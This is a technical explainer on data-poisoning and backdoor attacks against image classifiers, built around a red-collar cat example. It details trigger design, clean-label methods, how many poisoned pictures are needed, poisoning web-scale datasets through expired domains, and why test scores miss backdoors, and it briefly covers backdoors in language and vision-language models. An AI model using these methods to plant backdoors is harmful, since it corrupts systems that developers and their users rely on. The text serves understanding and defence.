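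The researchers took face-recognition networks trained by others and adapted them to the ten volunteers by retraining the last two layers. Each poisoned picture showed a volunteer wearing one of the objects but was labelled as the target volunteer. They repeated each attack with each of the ten volunteers as the target. At a poisoning rate of 25%, six of the seven objects had success rates between 98% and 100% on the VGG16 network, and clean accuracy was at least 98%. The earrings reached only 69%, and clean accuracy fell to 92%. Results on two other networks were similar, although white tape reached only 81% on one of them.

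The researchers tested why the earrings failed. Size was an unlikely reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. They then mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the network's answer, and found that these were almost all on the face, even in a network poisoned with earrings. Finally, they moved the triggers digitally. An earring had a success rate of 99% on the face and 69% off it. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. The earrings failed because of their position, since a network that had learned to identify people by their faces gave little weight to anything beside them.

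A cat's collar, like an earring, is beside the face, so it might also fail as a trigger if a developer adapted an existing network that relied mostly on ears and muzzles. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned photographs could more easily learn that the neck matters. Nobody seems to have tested this with collars, but Wenger and colleagues ran a small experiment with objects instead of faces. They put a yellow smiley sticker on objects from nine classes, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time once 10% of the training pictures were poisoned.

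The attack on faces needed a poisoning rate of 15–25%, far above the 0.01% in the work of Chen and colleagues. Much of the gap is due to the small size of the data set. Wenger and colleagues trained on 80% of the 535 clean photographs, or 428, so a rate of 15% means about 75 poisoned pictures and 25% about 143. These numbers are not very different from the 57 that Chen and colleagues used.

The attack also worked when the attacker controlled only part of the data. Wenger and colleagues added pictures of 65 public figures to those of their volunteers, and mislabelled a quarter of the volunteers' pictures as one of the public figures. The attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time with sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos, 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape. In another test, the researchers digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto the training pictures, and people wearing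 the real objects could then set off the backdoor, so an attacker may not need to photograph anyone.

### False labels on unedited pictures

The dishonest labeller in the red-collar example does not add or edit any pictures, so has to find a trigger that is already in them. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues developed a way to search for one. They used collections whose labels list every object in each photograph, and counted how often each pair of objects appeared together. A good trigger appears with many other objects, and often with each of them. They then left out classes that often appeared with one another, because the network might otherwise link the false label to the wrong object. One trigger they found in Open Images, a large public collection, was jeans, which appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. Networks trained on pictures relabelled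 using these triggers behaved like those trained on photographs that researchers had staged to include a trigger.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* used a less visible feature. In its main experiment on CIFAR-10, this was a weighted sum of the pixel values in a three-by-three square in the bottom right corner. The researchers ranked the training pictures by this sum and labelled the top 5% "frog". A 20-layer network then answered "frog" for 89.9% of new pictures that already had a high enough sum, and for 48.2% of pictures that the attacker had slightly edited to raise the sum. For a different type of network, the rates were only 62.7% and 39.1%. Without the attack, both rates would be about 10%.

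When the attacker relabelled only 2% of the pictures, most pictures edited to include the trigger no longer set off the backdoor, but pictures that naturally contained it still did so fairly reliably. An attacker who wanted cats in red collars to be misclassified could therefore still succeed fairly reliably, but painting a collar onto another cat would usually fail. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* also notes that the attack may fail if the developer uses complicated data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. Cropping a picture, for example, can remove the corner that contains the trigger.

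FLIP, the method Jha and colleagues used to reach 99.4% on CIFAR-10, does not require the trigger to appear in the victim's training pictures. The attacker first trains "expert" networks on ordinary poisoned data, with the trigger pasted into some of the pictures, and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels for the unedited pictures that would make a new network's weights change in the same way. These labels start as lists of probabilities, and the attacker finally turns the most useful ones into plain false labels. The victim trains a network on the unedited pictures with these false labels, and its weights end up nearly the same as if the trigger had been there.

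The false labels in this attack follow no simple rule. Dey and Islam used FLIP with 1,500 false labels to make a network classify trucks as deer. Only 1,297 of those labels were on pictures of trucks, and only 1,209 were "deer". A check for many false labels in one class, or for many identical false labels, could miss some of them.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tested FLIP on six data sets and found that it often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy to reach a success rate above 50%. Jha and colleagues reported a loss of only 1.8 points, but on CIFAR-10 alone. Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP worked poorly if the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had planned for. They were promoting a rival method, so their comparison may be somewhat unfavourable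 to FLIP, but the dependence on the victim's network is a real weakness for an attacker who controls only labels.

One method trains a program to find a feature that is already present in some pictures, easy for a network to detect, and unrelated to the class, such as a certain background colour. The attacker then relabels the pictures that show this feature most strongly. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the pictures outside the target class, or about 225 of the 50,000 pictures in total, gave a success rate of 97.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network learned the trigger in 4 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the BadNets trigger.

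A red collar would meet the same three conditions, as long as dogs and cats are equally likely to wear one. But the 97.9% was measured on test pictures that the attacker's program had edited to show the feature strongly, and the program needed each picture's true class to do this. That figure does not measure how often an unedited picture with the same feature would be misclassified.

### How many poisoned pictures an attack needs

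The rates in these experiments differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but the numbers of pictures differ much less. Where the researchers published only a percentage, the number in the table is calculated from it.

| Work | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | Bright pixels in a corner | 10% | at least 6,000 | about 99% |
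| Chen and colleagues | Sunglasses, pasted in | 0.01% | 57 | about 90% |
| Wenger and colleagues, VGG16 | Objects worn on the face | 15–25% | 75–143 | 98% or more |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | Sum of nine pixels | 5% | up to 2,500 | 90% (natural) |
| Jha and colleagues | Pattern absent from the training data | 2% | 1,000 | 99.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Feature found by a program | 0.5% | 225 | 97.9% |

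These rates worked, but a lower one might have worked too. Abbasi and colleagues say in their 2025 survey that poisoning a small fraction of the training pictures is enough. That is a fair summary, but it doesn't much help a developer who wants to know how many false labels to worry about.

In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the target was a program that locates objects in video. The success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training pictures showed the trigger, so a backdoor triggered by an ordinary object does not always need the 15–25% used in the face experiments. Simpler programs are also vulnerable. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of classifier on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the backdoor worked at least 96.7% of the time in every case. The largest loss of clean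 accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned.

Models that answer questions about pictures seem to need somewhat higher poisoning rates. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had done poorly at a rate of 1% and found that all worked reliably at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three well-known attacks on one such model failed completely when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned.

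A percentage may be the wrong way to measure how much poison an attacker needs, however. For models that process only text, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays almost the same as the training set grows. If image classifiers behave similarly, a developer who collects ten times as many pictures gains little protection, even though the poisoning rate falls by a factor of ten. The similar numbers in the work of Chen and colleagues and of Wenger and colleagues suggest that image classifiers might behave this way, but the two groups' networks and triggers were too different for the comparison to be a proper test.

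In theory, the number can be as low as one, as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves for linear classifiers and a common type of neural network. The best triggers in this analysis change something about a picture that hardly ever varies among clean pictures. The bright pixel of Gu and colleagues was such a trigger, because its corner was dark in every clean digit. A red collar is a less extreme case, since pet photographs contain plenty of other red things, such as cushions and leads.

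The 100 false labels in the red-collar example are therefore a realistic number for an attack, but they might not work. They are more than the 57 pictures that were enough for the purple sunglasses and fewer than the 225 false labels that Xu and colleagues used. A collar is small, fur may hide part of it, and it appears in a different place in each photograph, so it is harder to learn than a bright pixel in a fixed corner. Whether the network is trained from scratch could matter as much as the exact number of false labels.

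In all these attacks, some training pictures have plainly wrong labels. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) points out that a person checking the data could easily spot them. Anyone who looked at the 100 poisoned photographs would see cats labelled "dog". An attacker who expects such a check therefore has to poison the pictures while leaving their labels correct.

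## Poisoned pictures whose labels are correct

A developer may find false labels without looking through the whole training set. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled pictures, each containing a trigger, among the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, used it to rank the whole training set by loss, and looked at the pictures with the highest loss. About 20 of the top 300 were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

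*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean training data, notes that clean-label attacks pass inspections that would immediately expose a false label. In such an attack, the attacker in the red-collar example could not label a cat "dog" and would have to alter correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that a network trained on them misclassifies a cat.

A clean-label attack can either target one particular picture or plant a backdoor. Researchers managed the single-picture attack on deep networks first.

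### Poison Frogs

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits the difference between what a person sees in a picture and how a network represents it. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of a cat as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes its pixels slightly, until the network's representation of it is almost the same as its representation of the cat. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the network learns to classify the altered picture as a dog, it also classifies the cat as a dog, because its last layer receives nearly the same input for both.

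This method is called feature collision. The poisoned picture *p* is the picture *x* that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where *t* is the picture the attacker wants misclassified (the cat), *b* is the picture the attacker starts from (the dog), and f(x) is the representation of *x* in the last layer before the answer. The first term measures how far the representation of *x* is from that of the cat, and the second measures how far its pixels are from those of the original dog. A larger β keeps the picture closer to the original. The algorithm starts with the dog and repeats two steps: it adjusts the pixels to bring the representation closer to the cat's, then moves them part of the way back towards the dog.

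In the first experiment, the researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each plus one poisoned picture. They did this 1,099 times, targeting a different test picture each time, and the network misclassified the target every time. Its median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack worked just as well when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255.

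A short calculation shows why one picture is enough. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the dog score minus the fish score can be written as s(x) = w·f(x) + c, where *w* is a list of weights and *c* is a constant. For the poisoned picture *p* and the chosen picture *t*,

|s(p) − s(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If the two representations are close together, the two scores are close too, unless the weights are very large. Retraining moves the poisoned picture's score well onto the "dog" side, and the chosen picture's score moves with it. Shafahi and colleagues found that the boundary between the two classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees, which put the poisoned picture on the correct side.

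The 100% success rate depended partly on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. The researchers say an attacker could not generally expect such a high rate.

### Why retraining the whole network is harder

The calculation assumes that f, the network's way of representing pictures, stays the same. If the developer retrains every layer, f changes, and the network can learn to tell the poisoned picture from the chosen one.

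Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog so that a small CIFAR-10 network's representation of it matched that of their target, a picture of an airplane. Retraining the network on the altered picture barely moved the boundary in the last layer. It changed the earlier layers, so that the network again represented the altered frog like other frogs and still represented the airplane like other airplanes. The alteration had relied on a flaw in how the early layers processed images, and training on the picture corrected that flaw.

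To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the chosen picture into each poisoned one, at 30% opacity, and made about 50 poisoned pictures, each from a different original. Retraining then could not easily find features that separated all 50 from the chosen picture, and it moved the chosen picture's representation into the wrong class along with theirs. With 50 poisoned dogs, the network classified the chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For airplanes, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen pictures and 70% on the 50 pictures the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

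The attack failed if the researchers left out the blending or the feature collision, or made all the poisoned pictures from one original. But blending makes the poison easier to see. The researchers thought a person would often miss it at 30% opacity, but said it was noticeable at 50%.

Even this experiment was easier than attacking an untrained network, because the network had already trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and the poisoned ones were included only for ten further passes through the data.

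### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

An attacker who wants to poison a network trained from scratch has to predict how the pictures will affect the whole of training. If Δ stands for the changes to the pictures, the attacker wants to minimise

ℓ(θ(Δ), t, "dog")

where θ(Δ) stands for the weights that the victim's network ends up with after training on the altered pictures. Working out the effect of a change in one pixel exactly would mean following it through every step of training, which is impractical for a deep network.

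Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, used an approximation that looks only two training steps ahead. To make the poisoned pictures work on networks the attacker has never seen, they averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each from random weights once it had trained long enough. They then tested the pictures on new networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the training set poisoned (500 pictures), the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test.

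Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains classifiers without telling customers how. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. The researchers attacked only classifiers they had ordered themselves.

Looking ahead in this way takes a lot of computing. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method. An attacker who could use false labels would simply add the chosen cat to the training set with the label "dog", and training on it would move the network's weights in a certain direction. The new method alters real pictures of dogs so that, together, they move the weights in nearly the same direction. With *P* poisoned pictures xᵢ and changes Δᵢ, the aim is

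∇ℓ(θ, t, "dog") ≈ (1/P) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, "dog")

The symbol ∇ℓ denotes the gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The algorithm matches only the direction of the two gradients and ignores their magnitude, which varies widely during training.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if training keeps moving the weights in a direction close enough to the one that would reduce the attacker's loss, and the steps are small enough, each step that reduces the victim's loss also reduces the attacker's. Their algorithm aligns the two directions for only one set of weights, taken from a network fully trained on clean data, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. But when they tracked a poisoned network through training, the two directions remained positively aligned on average, while in a clean network they were opposed.

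Poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures gave a success rate of 90% on an 18-layer network. Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet's more than one million training pictures gave a success rate of 80%, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255. Making the poisoned ImageNet pictures took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while the researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

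The attacker also has to plan for data augmentation. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack always worked when the victim trained on the pictures as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly cropped and mirrored them. When the attacker's algorithm applied similar random changes while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91%.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Each of these attacks targets a picture the attacker already has. A backdoor has to work on future pictures, so the network has to learn the trigger itself.

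An attacker can put the trigger on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, for example by collecting photographs of dogs in red collars. This mostly failed when Tsipras and colleagues tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white pattern in one corner. Even when a quarter of the pictures in the target class had the pattern, the success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

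The calculation in the previous section explains why. There, 100 mislabelled cats pushed up the weight from the collar unit with a total force of 99. A dog to which the network already gives a 99% probability of "dog" pushes with a force of only 0.01, so 100 correctly labelled dogs push with a total force of 1. The network learns little about the collar because it already classifies the dogs correctly without it.

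Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. If the changes reduce the probability of "dog" to 10%, for example, each dog pushes the collar weight with a force of 0.9, almost as much as a mislabelled cat. One method used a program that generates realistic pictures to blend each picture slightly with one from another class. The other turned each picture into an adversarial example for another network. Both methods kept the changes small enough that the labels still looked right.

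The adversarial examples worked better than the blended pictures. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the blended pictures were merely blurry, so the network learned to use the trigger only when a picture had few other clear features. An adversarial example contains features of a wrong class, and the network has to learn to rely on the trigger instead. The attacker needs the network to do the same later, when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else.

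With 75 adversarial pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack's success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes. To check that the network had learned the trigger, the researchers measured the loss on the poisoned training pictures with the trigger removed. The loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was not recognising the pictures by their ordinary features.

The black-and-white pattern was still easy to see, and random cropping and mirroring made it almost useless. The researchers fixed both problems by making the pattern much fainter and repeating it in all four corners. This version needed about 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. When the faint pattern triggered the backdoor in more than 20% of test pictures, the full-strength pattern triggered it in almost 100%.

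For the red-collar backdoor, the training set would contain slightly altered pictures of dogs in red collars, all labelled "dog". A person checking the pictures would have little reason to be suspicious, since many dogs wear red collars.

The attacker can even leave the trigger out of the training pictures. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, adapted the gradient method of Witches' Brew to target a whole class of pictures with a small coloured patch. Their algorithm alters the training pictures that affect the weights most, and retrains its own network several times to account for how the poison changes training. None of the poisoned pictures contains the patch, so a developer who searched the training set for it would find nothing. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 25% with 50 poisoned pictures to 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. With 500, clean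 accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

Another attack, *Narcissus* (2022), needs to alter at most 0.05% of the training data, and the attacker needs only some typical pictures of the target class. But according to *HalluProbe* (2026), backdoors with correct labels are generally less effective than those with false labels, though harder to notice.

### How the attacks perform under standard conditions

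The success rates above come from researchers who chose their own networks, pictures and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much these choices matter. They reproduced several attacks in roughly the original settings, then changed one condition at a time.

Feature collision was particularly fragile. Its success rate fell from 92% in the original setting to 4% when the victim used a common 18-layer network instead of the original, older design. The rate was 7% when no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, and also 7% when the researchers mirrored the chosen picture. An attack aimed at one photograph of a cat would therefore probably fail on a different photograph of the same cat.

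Some of the poisoned pictures also looked clearly wrong. Without a strict limit on pixel changes, feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable. A person might not know what the attacker intended, but would be unlikely to consider such a picture clean.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran all the attacks under the same conditions. They chose classes and pictures at random, limited pixel changes to 8 out of 255, and used the usual cropping and mirroring. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training pictures when the victim trained from scratch and 25 of 2,500 when the victim retrained only the last layer.

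| Attack | Original setting | Trained from scratch | Last layer only, network known to attacker | Last layer only, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 2.3% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 10% | 9.5% |
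| Witches' Brew | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested |

The two polytope attacks surround the chosen picture's representation with those of several poisoned pictures, making it roughly a weighted average of them. If the last layer puts all the poisoned pictures in one class, it must also put the weighted average of their representations in that class. The clean-label backdoor is an early version of Tsipras and colleagues' method. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a form of feature collision that leaves the trigger out of the training pictures.

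These results are a serious objection to the early claims, especially for a developer who trains from scratch or whose network the attacker doesn't know. They are less damaging to the clean-label backdoor than they look. In the original setting, its trigger was in one corner, and the usual cropping and mirroring reduced its success rate to 1%, but Tsipras and colleagues had already found this weakness and overcome it by putting the trigger in all four corners.

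The size of the training set also affected how often the attacks succeeded. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

Later attacks did better when the victim trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran Witches' Brew on the same benchmark and raised its average success rate to 41% by making the poison with six networks of three different designs. Souri and colleagues reached 85% with a hidden trigger, far above the 2.7% in the table, but they allowed pixel changes twice as large and used the same network design as the victim.

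An average success rate can also hide large differences between pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the Witches' Brew method on 100 pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10, trying to make the network assign each picture to each of the nine other classes. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times, with a poisoning rate of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Attacks succeeded most often, about 94% of the time, on pictures for which a clean network's answer kept changing during training. On pictures that the network classified reliably, the success rate was as low as 47% for some wrong classes.

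The researchers argue that tests should concentrate on the hardest pictures, because an average over random ones overstates what an attacker can do. That is right for an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified, but an attacker who can choose among many pictures would do better than the average.

### How outsiders' pictures get into training sets

These attacks work only if the poisoned pictures reach the victim's training set. An outsider can post pictures on the web for a program to collect, but usually controls only a small share of what the program finds. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results came from. Depending on the class, the largest single source supplied between 5 (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog") of the 100 pictures. In a data set with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who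 controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the whole.

Attackers can also poison some very large data sets by buying expired website names. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied collections such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures with a caption for each. The organisation that publishes such a list does not supply the pictures, so every developer has to download them. Some website names expire before the download, and anyone can then buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

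Carlini and colleagues bought some of these expired domain names for ten data sets and recorded who requested pictures from them, but supplied none. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time, although the replaced pictures made up 0.00025% of the data.

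An attacker who replaces pictures in this way can't change the captions, but may not need a clean-label attack. If a caption describes a dog, the attacker can put a picture of a cat in a red collar at that address, which makes the caption a false label. The caption was correct when the list was made, so checking the original pictures would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to check the pictures the developer downloaded, and there are hundreds of millions of them, too many for people to look at them all.

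As their main safeguard, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture with the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so the developer's computer can discard any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six of the data sets adopted this, and the researchers added the check to the most widely used download program.

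The check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress their images. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it. Hashes also don't protect against a picture that was already poisoned when the list was made.

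Other data sets use copies of websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker can make a harmful edit just before the site is copied, and it stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in a random order, or holding each copy back long enough for trusted editors to correct it. These measures depend on someone noticing the edit, which is much harder if people can't see the change.

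### Whether anyone has done this

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domain names to poison a data set. They searched two data sets for websites that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the data set was made. They found one such site in the smaller data set, but its new owner was only showing advertisements, and they found none in LAION-400M. In 2023, they wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set.

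This is weak evidence that no such attack had happened. The search covered two data sets and one method, and in LAION-400M the researchers could examine only a sample of the websites with changed pictures. The search would also have missed a carefully altered picture that was on its owner's website from the start, which is how Shafahi and colleagues imagined an attacker delivering a poisoned frog.

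## Why a good test score does not rule out tampering

Someone who receives a trained classifier can examine its answers, its weights and, if the supplier provides it, the training data. The answers are the easiest to check, because anyone with labelled pictures can run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. Gu and colleagues assume that the customer keeps back some labelled pictures and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, which might come from a contract or from a simpler network that the customer has trained.

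A backdoored network can pass a test because the score depends only on the pictures in the test set. If few or none of them contain the trigger, the network gives nearly the same answers as a clean one, so it gets nearly the same score. For example, testing on ordinary digits would not have revealed the bright-pixel backdoor of Gu and colleagues, however many digits were used.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that an attack could be detected if it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Its backdoored networks had the same accuracy on ImageNet as a network trained on clean data, 68.49%. Random label errors are often easier to notice. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a linear classifier trained on clean data got 90.05% of MNIST test digits right. Randomly changing 20% of the training labels reduced this to 83.00%. A backdoor that used the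 same share of the training set reduced it only to 89.80%, and worked on 98.8% of the digits with the trigger.

### How much accuracy a backdoor costs

Suppose that a share *q* of the test pictures show cats in red collars. If a backdoored network misclassifies a share *s* of them and an honest network a share *e*, and the two do equally well on everything else, the backdoor lowers accuracy by

q(s − e)

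If 10 of 10,000 test pictures show collared cats, and only the backdoored network gets them wrong, its accuracy is 0.1 percentage points lower.

A smaller test set may contain no collared cats. If 0.1% of cats wear a red collar, a random sample of 1,000 cats has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including none. The tester would need about 3,000 cats for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, one collared cat adds only one mistake to the dozens that an untampered network would make anyway.

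Accuracy also varies slightly between networks trained on the same untampered data, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 in exactly the same way. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over 50 runs on ImageNet. Those runs all started from the same pre-trained weights, which probably made them more alike.

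For a classifier with two classes, Jordan derives a simple formula for this variation. Suppose that a share *p* of the trained networks call a certain picture a cat. Earlier research had found that roughly a share *p* of all such pictures really are cats. The average error rate on them is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). For each picture, the variance between networks is p(1 − p), which is half the error rate. If mistakes on different pictures are independent, the variance of the score on *n* test pictures is about

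error rate / 2n

For a classifier with an error rate of 2%, the score on a test of 10,000 pictures has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Misclassifying ten cats because of the poisoning would lower the score by 0.1 points, so the developer could easily attribute the drop to chance.

A larger test set makes the drop in accuracy easier to detect. In the red-collar data set, about 1% of the cats wear the collar. A correctly labelled test set of 2,000 pictures, half of them cats, would contain about ten collared cats, and misclassifying them all would lower accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points. With an error rate of 3%, the standard deviation is 0.27 points, so the drop is less than two standard deviations. With 20,000 pictures, the drop would still be about 0.5 points, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.09, making the drop clearly larger than chance variation.

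A small drop in accuracy caused by poisoning would stand out only to someone who knew what a clean network should score. A developer who has only the poisoned data can't train a clean network for comparison, and retraining on that data would probably plant the same backdoor again. Comparing a few training runs would not be enough to confirm a small drop either. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of a classifier differed by an average of 0.1 points over three runs each, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 0.8.

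Networks with equal scores can behave differently even when nobody has tampered with them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of which networks would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. A backdoor is a more extreme case, since the attacker chooses the kind of picture on which the networks will differ.

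### When the test set is poisoned too

These calculations assume that the test labels are correct. Developers often have one large pool of pictures labelled and then set some aside for testing. If the dishonest labeller worked through the pool before it was split, the test set will contain the same kind of false labels as the training set.

If the developer holds back a random 2,000 of the 20,000 cat and dog pictures for testing, about ten of them will be collared cats labelled "dog", and probably at most one will be a collared cat with the right label. A backdoored network classifies all of these cats as dogs, which matches nearly all of their labels. A network without the backdoor classifies them as cats and loses about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. A developer choosing between the two networks, perhaps from different suppliers, would then have a reason to prefer the backdoored one.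 Testing the collared cats separately would be even more misleading, because the backdoored network would score about 95% on them and the other about 5%.

Ordinary label errors can mislead developers in the same way. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the existing errors in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets did not change how networks ranked. But when they raised the share of mislabelled ImageNet pictures by 6 percentage points, an 18-layer network outperformed a 50-layer one on the corrected labels. A developer who saw only the original labels could have picked the worse network.

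A newer kind of attack offers developers a higher test score to get them to use the poisoned data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested it on language models in 30 combinations of task, model and attack. The models' test scores rose in every case, and the backdoors worked at least 82% of the time. In one version, the attacker supplies both the training data and the test set, and plants the same shortcut to the expected answers in both. The backdoor examples are only in the training data, so searching the test set for the trigger would find nothing.

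The higher scores are less surprising than they sound because, for at least two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared each model's score with its score before the extra training. Training on relevant examples would probably have improved the model even without any poison. Nobody seems to have tried the attack on image classifiers, although it does not depend on text.

A developer can test a classifier on images from a separate source, with labels the attacker has not touched, but measuring whether a backdoor works also requires images that contain its trigger. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) considers a hypothetical developer who has a small clean dataset, a fifth the size of the poisoned one. It reports accuracy on images held back from each dataset, and attack success on a third set in which every image was poisoned. A real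 developer could build the clean set, but would have to know the trigger to build the third.

Relabelling the test pictures takes less work but is less reliable. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that people were much better than existing automatic methods at spotting poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with changed labels, but still missed many. If the checkers corrected only five of the ten false labels in the red-collar test set, the honest and backdoored networks would score about the same.

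### Losses that an average hides

A backdoor that barely changes the overall score may still noticeably lower accuracy on one class. The traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues had the following accuracy on clean pictures.

| Network | Stop signs | Speed limits | Warnings | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
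| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, while the published average across the three classes fell by 2.9. A simple average would have fallen by 4.3 points; the published figure differs presumably because some signs were more common than others. With the flower trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points, but the published average rose slightly.

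All three backdoored networks lost the most accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class. The reason isn't obvious, since a backdoor should make the "speed limit" label more common. A customer who compared each class's accuracy with that of a clean network might well have become suspicious of the bomb network. Without that comparison, its 76.3% accuracy on speed-limit signs could simply mean that those signs are hard to recognise.

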